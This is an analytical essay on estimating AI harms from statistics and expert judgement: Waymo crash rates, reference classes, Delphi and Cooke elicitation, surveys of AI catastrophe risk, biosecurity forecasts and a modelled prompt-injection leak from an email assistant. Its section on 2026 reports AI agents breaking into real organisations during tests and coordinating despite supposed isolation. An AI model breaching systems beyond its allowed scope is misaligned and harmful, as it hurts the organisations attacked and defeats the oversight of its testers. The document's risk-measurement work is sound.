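Waymo's researchers have published peer-reviewed comparisons of this kind. The first large one covered 7.1 million miles and found 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. That is about four crashes in total. The Poisson interval for four events is 1.1 to 10.2, or about 0.15 to 1.4 per million miles, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

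*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with eight times the distance, which was enough to compare eleven types of crash separately. Overall, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with reported injuries, with airbag deployments and with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark. The largest reduction came from collisions between vehicles at junctions. Those with a reported injury were 96% less frequent (95% interval 87% to 99%), and those that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). The researchers found no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse.

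The result depends on which human drivers serve as the benchmark. A national average would include motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on city streets. Kusano and colleagues matched the human figures to the kinds of vehicle, the kinds of road and the places in which Waymo drove. This is a better comparison, but it requires several choices, and the researchers making them work for Waymo. The crash reports and the mileage are public, so a sceptic can redo the calculation with another benchmark, which outsiders could not do with OpenAI's replayed conversations.

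Crashes are also reported differently for Waymo cars and human drivers. A Waymo car records every bump and its operator has to report crashes, while people often drive away. The regulator has estimated that about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. This underreporting makes human drivers look safer than they are, so correcting for it strengthens Waymo's case. But the estimate of a third is uncertain, which makes the corrected benchmark uncertain too.

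56.7 million miles is still too few to support a claim about deaths, because it is only about a fifth of the distance without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed. The evidence on injuries is much stronger, but it supports a claim about deaths only if deaths and injuries fall together. They might not, because a driverless car might make fewer small mistakes but occasionally make a terrible one.

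A crash rate also leaves out failures that are not crashes. The AI Incident Database includes reports of Waymo taxis that obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, drove into closed motorway construction zones, and entered a flooded road. These incidents have no human benchmark, since the police do not count how often human drivers obstruct ambulances.

### Harms that have not happened yet

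Incident records contain no cases of many of the harms that worry regulators most. Suppose the company behind the invented assistant wants to know how often the assistant will forward a customer's entire mailbox to an attacker. The earlier version never did this in 40 million tasks. By the rule of three, that record rules out only rates above about one in 13 million tasks, so it is compatible with up to 9 such events in a year of 120 million tasks.

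The company could get more data by widening the *reference class*, the group of past cases it treats as similar enough to count. Suppose, again with invented figures, that all email assistants on the market have carried out 6 billion tasks and forwarded two entire mailboxes. At that rate, this company would expect 0.04 events a year, or one in 25 years, with a 95% range from one in about 200 years to one in 7. The company could also count every case in which attackers emptied a mailbox by any means, including stolen passwords, and get a far higher estimate.

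No formula determines the right reference class. A narrow class resembles the system closely but contains few cases, while a broad one contains many, most of which may have little to do with the system. An analyst can at least choose two or three reasonable classes before looking at their rates, and report the results from each. If the results differ by a factor of a hundred, the choice of class is the main source of uncertainty, and the Poisson interval around any one of them is far too narrow.

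It helps to count only the past cases that could have produced the harm. If an assistant can draft messages but not send them, even a billion of its tasks are no evidence of how often assistants send out the contents of a mailbox. Including those tasks lowers the estimated rate, because they add to the number of tasks but could not have added to the number of incidents.

A change to the system raises the same problem. The company has retrained the assistant since the three leaks in 40 million tasks, so strictly speaking the new version has no record. The company could keep the old record but give it less weight. Counting it at a third of its size, as one leak in 13.3 million tasks, leaves the central projection at 9 leaks a year but widens the range from 2–26 to about 0.2–50. This is reasonable if the company has no idea whether the new version is better or worse. But if the retraining also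 gave the assistant access to calendars, the rate may have gone up, in which case the wider range would still be centred too low.

Waymo's mileage total has this weakness as well. It combines miles driven by successive versions of the software in a handful of American cities with little snow. The total is good evidence about the next version only if the updates are small and the cities are similar.

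### The agent break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests several times, a harm that had almost no public record before then. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, examined the records and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during faulty tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident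 in September.

A search of the public record in June for cases of AI agents breaking into outside organisations during tests would have found few or none. That result would have been misleading, partly because some of Anthropic's incidents, which dated back to April, had already happened but were not public. The record also consisted mostly of tests on weaker models, many of which could not have broken into a well-defended company. The tests relevant to estimating the risk were the much smaller number in which a capable agent could reach real systems.

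Lesser escapes should be more common than break-ins, so they might have served as a warning. But the AI Incident Database normally leaves out failures that stay inside a test, and laboratories have little reason to announce them. A record of these near misses would have to come from the laboratories.

Even after the disclosures, incidents are hard to count from the databases. Atherton held back several agent incidents from late July for the next roundup. A 4 September entry in the OECD's monitor combines the Hugging Face break-in with a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Another, dated 14 September and placed in Israel, combines break-ins by both companies' agents with general warnings about AI and hacking. Counting these entries would not give the number of attacks or victims.

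The analyst also has to decide what counts as one event. The Hugging Face attack could count as one break-in or as 700 agents misbehaving, but the agents exchanged messages and worked together, so they represent far fewer than 700 independent failures. Counting each organisation as one event gives about five. The Poisson interval for five events runs from 1.6 to 11.7, which would be a usable range if the analyst knew the exposure. Calculating a rate requires the number of comparable tests that laboratories ran over the same months, including laboratories that have disclosed nothing.

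## Obtaining and weighing expert judgement

The company behind the invented email assistant has to ask people who know about attackers how many emails attackers will plant next year. Asking carefully gives the company an estimate with a range and recorded reasons, and reduces the influence of the most confident person in the room.

### Running an elicitation

The company first has to choose its experts. A bank's fraud investigator may know more about next year's attacks than a specialist in language models. Variety also counts for more than numbers, because experts who read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, the average of five experts is only as accurate as the average of 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.7 independent ones. This is the formula for related prompts again, and adding more experts of the same kind can never raise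 the figure above 2. (Language models that stand in for experts are probably even more alike.)

Next, the company needs a question whose answer somebody can check, such as "How many planted emails opened by the assistant in 2027 will our security staff confirm?" rather than "How serious is the threat from planted emails?" The wording also has to make clear whether one template sent to 1,000 customers counts once or 1,000 times. Otherwise, two experts who agree about what will happen could give answers that differ by a factor of 1,000.

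Each expert then answers privately, giving the lowest plausible number, the highest plausible number, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. The best guess comes after the range because people who start with it tend to stay too close to it and give ranges that are too narrow. Suppose one expert answers 500, 8,000, 2,000 and 80%. To compare this range with other experts' ranges, the analyst can widen it to a common confidence level of 90% by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/80. The range becomes about 310 to 8,750. The adjustment is crude, but it helps correct for cautious and bold experts meaning different things by "plausible".

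The analyst shows the experts each other's answers without names, and the group discusses the reasons behind them. Answers may differ because one expert misread the question, or because another knows that criminals have started selling a new attack kit. The experts then answer again in private, so that nobody has to defend their first number or defer to a senior colleague. The analyst combines these second answers.

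Experts' ranges can be hard to combine. If one expert expects 1,000 to 2,000 planted emails and another expects 10,000 to 20,000, averaging the endpoints gives 5,500 to 11,000, which both experts would consider unlikely to contain the true number. Averaging their probability distributions instead keeps both original ranges as possibilities.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's test questions

Researchers at RAND developed the *Delphi method* in the 1950s. Participants answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds. They never have to meet, so the method works for hundreds of people in different countries. However, participants may move towards the middle of the group without having heard a good reason to.

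Ecologists in Australia developed the *IDEA protocol* ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). It closely resembles the procedure described above, with a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. The facilitator does not push for agreement, and the analyst usually gives every expert equal weight.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at TU Delft, wanted experts to earn their weight. In his method, each expert also answers a set of test questions, often about ten, to which the analyst knows the answers. For each one, the expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values mark out four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If the actual shares over N questions are s₁ to s₄ and the expected shares are p₁ to p₄, the mismatch is

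I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by chance. The analyst calculates it by comparing 2N × I to a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. The numbers of true answers that fall into expert A's four intervals are 1, 4, 5 and 0, which gives A a calibration score of 0.68. For expert B the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, which gives a score of 0.0018. Six of the ten true answers lie outside ranges that should have contained about nine of them. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. Calibration scores vary far more than narrowness scores, so B would have almost no influence on the result.

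However, a score based on ten questions depends a lot on luck. If two of B's six misses had fallen just inside the ranges, one at each end, B's score would have been 0.10, or 56 times as high.

Performance weights nearly always beat equal weights on the questions used to set them, but that is weak evidence that they do better on other questions. In 2008, Robert Clemen tested the weights on questions he had held back and found no clear advantage. Abigail Colson and Cooke later split the test questions in 33 newer studies, using some to set the weights and the rest to score them, and performance weighting did better in most of the studies. Cooke has a stake in that result, and both checks relied on test questions because the answers to the real ones seldom become known. Performance weighting probably helps when the test questions resemble the real question. The invented company could ask about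 last year's attacks on similar products, but for a harm that has never happened, nobody knows which test questions would be relevant.

| | Delphi | IDEA | Cooke's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of views | Written, usually anonymous | Discussion between two private rounds | Optional |
| Weights | Usually equal | Usually equal | Based on test questions |
| Main weakness | Experts may drift to the middle | A persuasive speaker may sway the group | Relevant test questions may not exist |

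Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about hazards that could end civilisation or humanity. They found no single best method, but recommended that researchers in the field use Delphi and other structured elicitation methods more often. They also complained that these researchers often repeat figures from poor work when better estimates exist.

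### Three averages of the same five answers

Suppose the invented company asks five experts how likely the assistant is to forward at least one customer's entire mailbox to an attacker next year. They answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 4%, 10% and 30%.

| Method | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Mean | 8.8% |
| Median | 4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.1% |

For the last method, the analyst turns each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability. The highest of the three answers is nearly eight times the lowest.

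The mean is the right way to combine the answers if one of the experts is correct and the company has no idea which. It depends mostly on the highest answers. If the most worried expert said 60% instead of 30%, the mean would rise to 14.8%, but the geometric mean of odds would rise only to 1.5%.

If new evidence multiplies every expert's odds by the same factor, the geometric mean of those odds changes by that factor too. This is an advantage over the mean, but the geometric mean is very sensitive to answers near zero. If the most sceptical expert said one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the result would fall from 1.1% to 0.45%, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. People are bad at telling such small probabilities apart, so this is a serious drawback for rare harms. The median avoids both problems, but it ignores an extreme answer from the one expert who knows something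 the others don't.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues found in 2014 that averaging the logarithms of the odds, and then pushing the result further from 50%, gave better forecasts of geopolitical events than a plain average. The questions resolved within months, and the finding is little help in deciding how to combine estimates of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The company should choose how to combine its five experts' estimates before it sees them. It should publish all five, because a single figure would hide that two of the experts think the event almost impossible and two think it a serious possibility.

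### The study of 272 experts

The largest recent elicitation on AI harm, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method to survey 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. It covered 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content to AI-assisted weapons. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk.

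On the first assumption, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
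| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

With pragmatic efforts, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

These figures depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe, for which the paper's abstract gives the example of "more than 1 million deaths or more than USD 100B in financial loss". The full scale has ten columns, including privacy, democracy and the environment, and harm that reaches the top level in any of them counts as a catastrophe. These top levels are far from equivalent. American regulators have commonly valued preventing one death at around $10 million, so $100 billion corresponds to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the threshold for deaths.

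The financial column is also inconsistent, because it describes its top level as "economic collapse" but sets the threshold at $100 billion, about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. An expert who went by the words would give a much lower probability than one who went by the number. The scale doesn't specify whether losses can add up over five years or must come from one event. It also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, because the researchers raised the threshold after $10 billion proved too low in a pilot test. One participant asked whether the survey meant total harm or only the increase in harm due to AI.

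The form of the question may also have raised the estimates. People who are unsure tend to spread probability evenly over the options offered, which here would put 20% on catastrophe. The paper doesn't show how many experts did this, but the tendency could help explain why they gave even toxic content and unequal performance across groups a probability of catastrophe above 5% after mitigation.

All the published probabilities are means. If four fifths of a panel said 2% and the rest said 60%, the mean would be 13.6%, although most of the panel thought a catastrophe very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about this part of the scale, so medians would have been useful too. Anyone can calculate them from the public data.

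The choice of panel probably pushed the results upwards as well. The researchers recruited partly through a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues' nominations, 163 (20%) completed the survey. If those respondents put a risk at 20% on average and the others would have put it at 5%, the average for everyone invited would be 8%. The experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, and people often choose to study a danger because it worries them. The confidence intervals in the table don't account for these selection effects. They show how much the average would vary with a different draw of similar people, and they assume that the experts' errors are independent.

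Drop-out matters less. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds. The paper's number of raters for each risk matches the number who claimed expertise in it at the start, so it is unclear whether the averages include the last answers of those who left. If they don't, the average chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities would still be about 17% even if everyone who left would have put it at zero. But a risk that scored 11% would fall below 10% if the leavers' average was under about 6%. Drop-out could therefore change the count of 18 without changing the general picture. It could also make the panel look more united than it was, if people who disagreed with the majority were more likely to leave.

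Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates for the 18 risks into a probability that at least one causes a catastrophe, because they did not ask for the joint probability and the catastrophes probably overlap. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, that probability would be 85%. They also describe the numbers as expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. They are less careful on their public web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, where the headline is that 18 of the risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%. The study is better evidence of which risks this group of specialists worries about most than of how likely any risk is.

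### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

A narrower question makes the answers easier to interpret. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters* (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The participants then estimated how that probability would change if AI reached certain capabilities by early 2026, or if governments and companies introduced certain safeguards.

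| Situation | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Conditional forecasts like these show what the experts think drives the risk, and anyone can check whether a condition has come true. They also have to fit together. A forecaster's baseline cannot be lower than the probability of the condition multiplied by the risk if it holds. Someone who gives 0.3% and 1.5% must therefore think the condition has at most a 20% chance of coming true. (Group medians need not follow this rule exactly.)

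The condition had already been met. In April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the virology test to OpenAI's o3 model and found that it matched a top team. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Although they knew a great deal about viruses, they were years out on what existing AI systems could do, so it makes sense to brief a panel on current test results before asking for its judgement.

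By the experts' own figures, this news should have raised the risk to about 1.5%. Later in 2025, the institute asked another panel of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists almost the same question, this time also counting epidemics that cause $1 trillion in damage. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median was again 0.3%. This suggests that people may see passing a test as a weaker sign of danger once a model has done it than they did when no model could. The two panels differed, however, so the result doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

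In the second survey, the panel's main task was to predict the results of the laboratory trial with novices before they were known. This time the forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. The median forecast was that 27% of participants with language models would complete the core tasks, and 12% of those without. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 16% and 8%, while virologists were furthest off, with 40% and 30%. People who know how to do a task may still misjudge how often beginners will fail at it. However, there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

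After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their forecast of an epidemic, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The panel had also said that if a repeat of the trial found that language models made novices five times as likely to succeed, it would only roughly double its estimate of the risk.

### Which forecasts have a track record

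*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them should happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, because even if ten independent events each have exactly a 10% chance of happening, there is a 35% chance that none of them will.

For the rare harms in this field, a single outcome is almost no help in judging which forecaster is more accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.3% chance of an epidemic of the kind described in 2028, and another gives 1.5%. If no such epidemic happens, the first gave that outcome a probability of 99.7% and the second 98.5%, so the evidence favours the first by a factor of only 1.01.

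| Question | When the answer comes | What it shows about the forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Planted emails confirmed next month | Every month | A good deal after a year or two |
| Result of one laboratory trial | Within a year | A little, and more if combined with other trials |
| A large human-caused epidemic in 2028 | Early 2029 | Almost nothing unless it happens |
| Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Too late to be useful | Nothing |

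The Forecasting Research Institute tried to connect the top and bottom of this range in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts on dangers including AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that the two groups would converge on good estimates, and how they failed to. On extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median AI expert said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. (When Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament, they give only the figure of roughly 3%, as though it came from the forecasters as a whole.)

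By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. But both had underestimated progress in AI, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models did much better than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters' estimates were further off.

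This weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction risk, because expecting slow progress is one reason to give a low estimate. It doesn't show that the experts' 3% is right. In the laboratory trial, the forecasters made the opposite error and expected too much from AI. Together, the results suggest that forecasters have underestimated how well models score on tests and overestimated what people can do with them. An estimate of harm depends on both judgements, and the errors may not cancel out.

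Accuracy in forecasting the laboratory trial and related outcomes does not seem to settle how likely a large epidemic is. The 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median of 0.18% for a large epidemic, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. That gap is much smaller than the spread within the panel, where the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%.

### The dispute over extinction probabilities

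In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base decisions on numbers like the tournament's 3% and 0.38%. They think all three ways of justifying a probability to a sceptic fail here. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but no past event resembles human extinction caused by AI closely enough to serve as a reference class. The second is to use theory, as astronomers do when they combine data on thousands of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the rate of large ones, but no comparable theory exists for how people will develop and govern AI. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

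The spread of the tournament's answers supports them. A quarter of the AI experts gave AI extinction a probability of at least 12%, while the lowest quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. The participants had spent months on the subject and had money at stake. Their written reasons contained few quantitative models, and few participants changed their minds. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay out prizes, so on long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that participants in any future tournament could do well at this by staying close to the published medians.

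They also argue that a track record can't be used to identify someone who overestimates rare events. Two forecasters could both know the true probability of every event and differ only in that one never gives a figure below 1%. If true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for us to be confident of seeing the difference with the logarithmic score, a standard scoring rule, and about a trillion with the Brier score, another such rule.

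Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects both alike, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough with the logarithmic score. If all the questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. A forecast of 1% for events that are really one in a million is even easier to detect as wrong, because by the rule of three, 300 such events in a row failing to happen would contradict it. So overestimates of rare events can be detected where there are hundreds of similar, independent cases, such as failures of a particular kind of software. There are no such cases for extinction, so the argument depends more on the lack of a reference class than on the mathematics of scoring.

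Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason they can examine, and that an expert estimate of, say, 3% is not enough by itself. They see several reasons why the estimates may be too high, including that people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks or take up forecasting. They accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build up a record, and they want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence.

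The strongest reply is that a government's decisions can imply a probability even if it refuses to state one. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would cut the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the probability of the disaster is above 1%. A government that weighs costs and benefits in this way and rejects the measure is acting as though the probability is below 1%. Beard and colleagues similarly hold that prioritising dangers and trading one off against another requires numbers. They add that someone who states a subjective probability has to give reasons, which others can then challenge.

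This reply shows that decisions involve an implicit judgement about probability, but not that experts can supply a good one. The decision in the example requires only a view on whether the probability is above 1%, but the tournament's answers lie on both sides of that line. Narayanan and Kapoor would look for policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including negligible ones. A reader commenting on their essay asks whether the policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high, and notes that uncertainty also applies to the essay's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. That claim is a judgement about probability too, and it has no better reference class than the estimates the essay rejects.

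Expert estimates are easier to debate when the calculations behind them are explicit. Beard and colleagues describe two published estimates of the chance that research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Each is the probability of a laboratory infection multiplied by the probability that it escapes containment, yet they differ by more than seven orders of magnitude. Neither figure deserves much trust on its own, but because both calculations are public, critics can see which inputs differ and look for evidence on them.

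## Combining the evidence into one estimate

The company behind the hypothetical email assistant now has a figure for every step from a planted email to a leak. The compliance rate comes from the first red-team test, so the result applies to the assistant as it was before retraining.

| Step | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Planted emails the assistant opens in a year | 2,400 | Experts |
| The assistant obeys | 2.25% | Red-team test, corrected for the judge's errors |
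| The filter misses the message | 20% | Experts, who gave a range of 5% to 50% |
| The message contains private data | 30% | Messages the assistant wrote in the test |

Multiplying the four figures gives the expected number of leaks:

2,400 × 0.0225 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 3.24 a year

The assistant obeys 54 planted emails a year. The filter misses about 11 of the resulting messages, and about 3.24 of those contain private data, which is one leak in 37 million tasks. If leaks happen independently, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−3.24), or 96%.

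This estimate depends on how skilled criminals are and how many emails they plant, which no test of the assistant can measure. Criminals may be less skilled than the testers. If their emails work a fifth as often, the company should expect 0.65 leaks a year, and the chance of at least one falls to 48%. Criminals may also plant more emails than the experts think, and ten times as many would mean about 32 leaks a year. The same red-team result is therefore consistent with a leak every 18 months or one every 11 days.

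### When the incident record disagrees

The incident record for the same version shows three leaks in 40 million tasks, which projects to 9 leaks a year. The company should find out why this differs from the estimate of 3.2 before deciding whether to average the two.

The difference could be due to chance. Forty million tasks is four months of use, and at 3.24 leaks a year, about 10% of four-month periods would have three or more. The record may also include leaks that the calculation leaves out, since the calculation covers only those caused by planted emails. If two of the three recorded leaks happened because the assistant sent a statement to the wrong customer, only one relevant leak remains, which projects to 3 a year.

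If neither explanation holds, one of the four estimates is probably wrong, and the filter's log can help show which. The table gives the expected numbers over the four months under three explanations.

| Explanation | Emails obeyed | Messages blocked | Messages missed | Expected leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The estimates are right and the company was unlucky | 18 | 14 | 4 | 1.1 |
| There were three times as many planted emails | 54 | 43 | 11 | 3.2 |
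| The filter misses 60% of messages, not 20% | 18 | 7 | 11 | 3.2 |

About 43 blocked messages in the log would suggest more attacks, or an assistant that obeys more often, while about seven would suggest a weak filter. The company could fix a weak filter, but it would not discover the problem by averaging the two figures to get 6.1.

### Working with ranges

Single figures hide how uncertain each step is, so analysts usually give each factor a range and combine the ranges with *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws one value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results show how likely each number of leaks is.

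Suppose the company sets these 90% ranges: 600 to 6,000 planted emails, 0.75% to 4.8% compliance, 5% to 50% missed by the filter, and 20% to 42% with private data. It gives each factor a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. (About 0.4% of the draws for the filter would exceed 100%, so a real analysis should use a distribution that stops there.) For lognormal distributions there is an exact answer, which a long simulation would approach:

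| | Leaks a year |
|---|---|
| Mean | 3.2 |
| Median | 1.6 |
| 90% range | 0.24 to 11 |

The mean is the same as before, but the chance of at least one leak falls from 96% to 73%. A few simulated cases with very high leak rates pull the mean up to 3.2, and the rate is below that in 72% of cases. Multiplying the four lowest values, and then the four highest, would have given a range from 0.045 to 60, which is much too wide because four independent factors will hardly ever all be at the top of their ranges at once.

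The company can also use the simulation to include the incident record, which is better than averaging. If the company has looked for a cause of the gap and found none, it can weight each simulated leak rate by the probability that this rate would produce exactly three leaks in four months. The mean then rises to about 6.4 leaks a year, with a 90% range of roughly 2 to 14. This is valid only if the experts did not know about the three leaks when they made their estimates, because otherwise the company would be using the same evidence twice.

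### Safeguards that fail together

The calculation treats the failures of the assistant and the filter as independent. Suppose instead that one planted email in 20 comes from a skilled attacker. The assistant obeys 30% of these emails, and the filter misses 80% of the messages that they are designed to produce. For the other emails, the figures are 0.79% and 17%. The averages over all emails are still 2.25% and 20%, but the chance that both safeguards fail is now

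0.05 × 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.0079 × 0.17 ≈ 1.3%

Multiplying the averages gives 0.45%, about a third of that. Using the higher figure raises the expected number of leaks from 3.2 to about 9.5 a year, which would by itself explain the gap between the calculation and the incident record.

Multiplying two safeguards' failure rates underestimates how often both fail if some failures have a shared cause, and it does so by a larger factor as the safeguards get better. Suppose each safeguard fails once in 100 times, and a tenth of each one's failures have a shared cause, such as a trick that works on the language model inside both. They fail together about once in 900 times, which is 11 times as often as the one in 10,000 that multiplication gives. If each fails only once in 1,000 times and a tenth of the failures still have a shared cause, they fail together about 100 times as often as multiplication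 gives.

The ranges can also be linked, because attackers will probably plant more emails if the assistant obeys more often. If these two factors always rose and fell together in the simulation, the mean would increase from 3.2 to 4.8 leaks a year. In this example, that link matters less than the one between the two safeguards.

### A pilot on one step of a cyberattack

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has built risk models of this kind for cybercrime, beginning with a small study of a single step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to develop and install working malware at a large company after getting in through a deceptive email. Professional forecasters had estimated a 25% chance without AI.

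The experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The fastest human team solved the easiest of the five in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that was the hardest task their AI model could solve. They estimated a 30% to 35% chance with the models of early 2025, and a 40% to 65% chance with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

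Only seven experts, working in two groups, completed the two-hour workshop, and the researchers excluded two who had misread the question. On the fourth task, the three remaining experts in one group gave 55% to 60%, while the two in the other both gave 33%. The first group thought a model capable of such tasks would greatly help criminals with limited technical skill, while the second thought isolated puzzles show little about the complicated work of building real malware.

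Murray and colleagues call the gap between a test result and its real-world meaning the "inference gap", and conclude that more exercises of the same kind would not close it. One expert in the first group said 40% before the discussion and 55% after it. Because the members of each group influenced each other, the five answers should count as closer to two independent opinions than five.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

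The full study followed in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, worked in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the main kinds of attack.
2. Model each one with four factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage it does.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
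4. Choose test results that indicate how capable an AI model is.
5. Estimate how each factor changes as those results improve.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

The nine scenarios range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state that steals weapon designs. Others include sabotage of electricity networks and ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

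For ransomware attacks carried out without AI on small companies, the researchers assumed that 10 criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year, succeed 6.4% of the time and cause about $0.8 million in damage per success, which gives a total of $102 million a year. To check this estimate, they calculated that each group would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms. Scaled up to all ransomware groups, this comes to about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million in payments recorded worldwide for 2024. However, the check assumes that all the groups earn about the same. A participant in the experts' discussion pointed out that the top eight sellers of access to company networks account for 80% of listings, and that ransomware is probably similarly concentrated.

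The researchers used Cybench and BountyBench as indicators of AI ability. BountyBench is a set of real software weaknesses for which companies had paid rewards. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part, estimating the small-company ransomware scenario in two rounds with a discussion in between. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, so the researchers relied on simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. These were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, playing five different security specialists. The simulated experts also estimated the small-company scenario, and the table shows their most likely value for each quantity, with a 90% range in brackets.

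| Ransomware attacks on small companies | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task in both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attacks per group in a year | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.70m ($0.28m–1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–1.53m) |
| Total damage in a year | $103m ($9m–1,750m) | $196m ($30m–2,910m) |

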